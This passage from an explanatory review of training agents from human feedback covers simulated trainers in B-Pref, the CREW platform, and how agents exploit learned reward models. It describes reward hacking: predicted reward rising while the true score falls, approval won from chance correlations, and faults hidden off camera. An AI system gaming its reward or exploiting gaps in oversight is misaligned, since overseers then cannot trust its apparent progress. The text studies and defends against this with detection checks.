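Bowling appears in four rows, but only Warnell and colleagues used the original game. Only the last three studies use the same tasks, and they come from one research group. Several teams tested Deep TAMER, but each wrote its own version, with different delays and numbers of updates.

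Deep COACH did better than one version of Deep TAMER in Minecraft, and GUIDE did better than a different version in the mazes. These results don't show whether Deep COACH or GUIDE is better, and none of these studies compared the two directly.

### What simulated trainers make possible

A program can act as the trainer for thousands of sessions at almost no cost. Arakawa and colleagues used one to train each of four agents 30 times, then averaged the runs. Human trainers would need 30 hours of 15-minute sessions to do the same for one combination of delay and silence. A program can also change one property of the feedback and keep everything else the same, which no person can do reliably.

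*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a benchmark for learning from comparisons. It has two tasks with a simulated walking robot and two with a robot arm, and each run uses up to 20,000 comparisons. If each comparison took a person three to five seconds, ten runs at that maximum would take 167 to 278 hours.

The simulated trainer knows the true reward *r*. For a clip of *H* steps, it computes a weighted total

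S = Σ γ^(H−t) rₜ

The Bradley-Terry formula, with an extra factor β, then gives the probability that it prefers clip 1:

P₁ = e^(βS₁) / (e^(βS₁) + e^(βS₂))

A large β makes the trainer precise, and β = 0 makes it choose at random. With γ below 1, later steps count more, as they might for a person who mainly remembers the end of a clip. The benchmark has six trainers:

| Trainer | How it answers |
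|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the clip with the higher true total |
| Stoc | follows the formula with β = 1, so it often gets close calls wrong |
| Mistake | reverses 10 per cent of its answers |
| Skip | refuses to answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | uses γ = 0.9, which puts 65 per cent of the weight on the last 10 of 50 steps |

For Skip, "poor" means less than a tenth of the current agent's average reward for a clip of that length. This trainer therefore becomes stricter as the agent improves, which is the closest the benchmark comes to policy-dependent feedback.

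Lee and colleagues divide each agent's average return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means that the agent learning from comparisons did equally well. For the robot arm, they use success rates instead. They tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues. Both learned fairly efficiently from Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged walker, a hard task, agents did better when the trainer could declare a tie or skip a question than when it always chose one option. This suggests that trainers may be more useful if they admit when they are unsure.

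The scores appear only in graphs, but the button-pressing results of Cao and colleagues suggest how large the damage can be. Lee and colleagues tried a standard remedy on the two-legged walker with the Mistake trainer, using training labels of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, but it brought only marginal gains.

### Where programs differ from people

B-Pref has no live ratings, so it can't test delay or long gaps between signals. Its agents receive joint measurements rather than images, because Lee and colleagues wanted to keep learning from pixels separate. Each simulated trainer has only one fault, whereas a tired person may be late, careless and inconsistent at once.

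Poole and Lee make a similar objection to the program that rated DQN-TAMER's moves. Unlike people, the program wasn't biased towards praise, didn't react to the agent's current policy and didn't change its standards, so the results may not carry over to human trainers.

Christiano and colleagues ran the same method with comparisons from contractors and from a program. In most of their Atari games, the human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer simulated ones. A designer who plans from simulated results might therefore need up to two-thirds more comparisons from people. In Enduro, however, the human comparisons worked better than the simulated ones.

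These studies have no comparable figure for live ratings. The closest comparison is in GUIDE, where the same algorithm learned either from people's ratings or from a programmed reward for exploring and approaching the target. Zhang and colleagues call the programmed version an upper bound because it has no noise or delay. Agents trained by the 15 people with the best cognitive scores came closer to this bound than the whole group's agents did. But the bound was not a real limit, since the voting version of Pref-GUIDE later beat an expert-designed reward in both mazes.

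A simulated trainer is most useful for finding out what breaks a method. For live ratings, the designer could start with a program that rates perfectly and add one fault at a time: delays drawn from a real trainer's histogram, realistic silences, extra praise, and a standard that rises with the agent's average over its last ten attempts. There is no point in recruiting 50 people until the method can handle every one of these faults, and even then it still needs a test with people.

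### CREW as a shared test platform

CREW makes such tests easier to repeat. It is free, open-source software built on the Unity game engine, and it includes the modified Bowling game, the two mazes and a hide-and-seek game for teams. A person can rate an agent with two buttons or a hovering mouse, or take over the controls. Several sessions can run at once in different places, which let the researchers finish 50 sessions of about 40 minutes each within a week.

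The platform can save the agent's network, observations, actions, rewards and feedback at every time step, along with eye movements, heart activity or EEG. Another team can use these records to try a different delay or reward model on the same ratings, as Pref-GUIDE did with GUIDE's data.

In each task, the agent can also learn from either images or direct measurements, such as the positions of the ball and the pins. Comparing the two is a simple way to locate a fault. If an agent learns from the measurements but not from the images, the encoder is the likely cause. If it fails with both, the problem is more likely to be in the feedback or the learning rule.

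CREW also includes simulated trainers, but its documentation restricts them to debugging because their rules rely on knowledge that nobody has about a new task. Its built-in tasks are still few and fairly simple, and the original study tested only one method that learns from people.

### How an agent exploits its reward model

A reward model overestimates some rewards and underestimates others, but the agent looks for high predictions and so favours actions whose rewards are overestimated. Suppose four actions are equally good and the model's prediction for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. On average, the highest prediction will be 0.31 too high. With 100 such actions, it will be 0.75 too high. An agent that can pick any point on a map and adds up rewards over many steps has far more than 100 options.

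Sparse feedback makes the reward model's errors larger, because most behaviour is unlike anything the trainer has rated. The errors are also harder to find when the model's input is images. A thousand ratings are too few to rule out every chance correlation between praise and some detail of the background, and the agent may be able to use any such correlation to get high predicted approval without doing the task.

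While the trainer is present, their disapproval partly corrects the reward model's overestimates once the agent acts on them. This correction stops when the trainer leaves or when the agent practises much faster than anyone can rate its behaviour.

In their 2018 Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them. The predicted return rose during training while the actual game score fell. The same kind of model had worked as long as it kept receiving new labels, which in this test came from a program.

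Agents do not always exploit the learned reward. Lee and colleagues plotted the learned and true rewards over an episode, and the two rose and fell together reasonably well. But these models learned from a perfect trainer who kept answering questions about the agent's latest behaviour.

To detect exploitation, the designer can plot the average predicted feedback and the hidden score for each saved agent. Both should rise over training. If the prediction rises while the score stalls or falls, the agent has probably found an error in the reward model, although the trainer may instead want something the score doesn't measure. Watching the clips with the highest predictions usually shows which explanation is right.

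Several checks help:

- **Held-out feedback.** As with GUIDE's stand-in model, the strictest test uses ratings from the end of the session that the model has not trained on.
- **Ensembles.** The agent can subtract the disagreement among several models from their average. If five models predict 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for an action, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.37, which leaves 0.23. An action that all five rate close to 0.5 then wins.
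- **Renewed feedback.** The trainer comes back to rate the current agent, starting with the moments that the model rates highest. If the model predicts 0.8 and the trainer gives −0.2, the designer has found the error and the data to correct it.

Renewed feedback is the most reliable of the three because it covers what the agent does now. For a task without a score, it also replaces the hidden measure, and the ratings should ideally come from someone who did not train the agent. B-Pref offers some guidance on what to ask when time is short, because questions on which the models' predictions differed or were uncertain worked better than random ones on the four-legged walker.

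### What a live trainer cannot catch

Even an attentive trainer can rate only what is visible. A robot may overheat a motor or knock something over off camera while its movement on screen looks perfect. Problems also arise when the trainer sees more than the agent. If the trainer sees the whole maze but the agent sees only the part it has explored, the trainer will praise turns towards a treasure that the agent cannot locate. The CREW experiments therefore gave people and agents the same view.

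A jerk that lasts one time step may damage a real machine, but it will go unrated because it is too brief for a trainer to react to. In Bowling, a step lasts 0.05 seconds, so four pass before even the quickest trainer can respond. Slowed-down recordings or an automatic limit on sudden movements will catch such faults.

Other faults develop too slowly for a person watching to notice. If an agent's success rate in the maze drops from 90 to 80 per cent, it will fail about eight times in 40 attempts instead of four. Those attempts take up to ten minutes, and few people would notice the difference without counting. A program that tests each saved agent on 100 episodes is much more likely to detect the drop.

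### From symptom to first remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted feedback rises, hidden score stalls or falls | the agent exploits an error in the reward model | collect ratings of its current behaviour and retrain the model |
| Many signals, but no clear change in behaviour | wrong delay or too few updates | measure the trainer's delay, then increase the updates per signal |
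| The agent circles and never finishes | praise adds up around a loop | use the ratings only to choose actions, not as reward |
| One action persists despite criticism | the policy has become nearly certain | return to an earlier copy and add an entropy term |
| A learned behaviour disappears | later updates have overwritten it | restore a saved copy and lower the step size |
| The model fits early ratings but not late ones | the trainer's standards have drifted | train on recent ratings or on local comparisons |
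| Good results in training, poor ones in new conditions | the network relies on scenery | check what the encoder keeps, then vary the training scenes |
| Success with a program, failure with people | the simulated feedback was too clean | add measured delays, silences and mistakes to the program |
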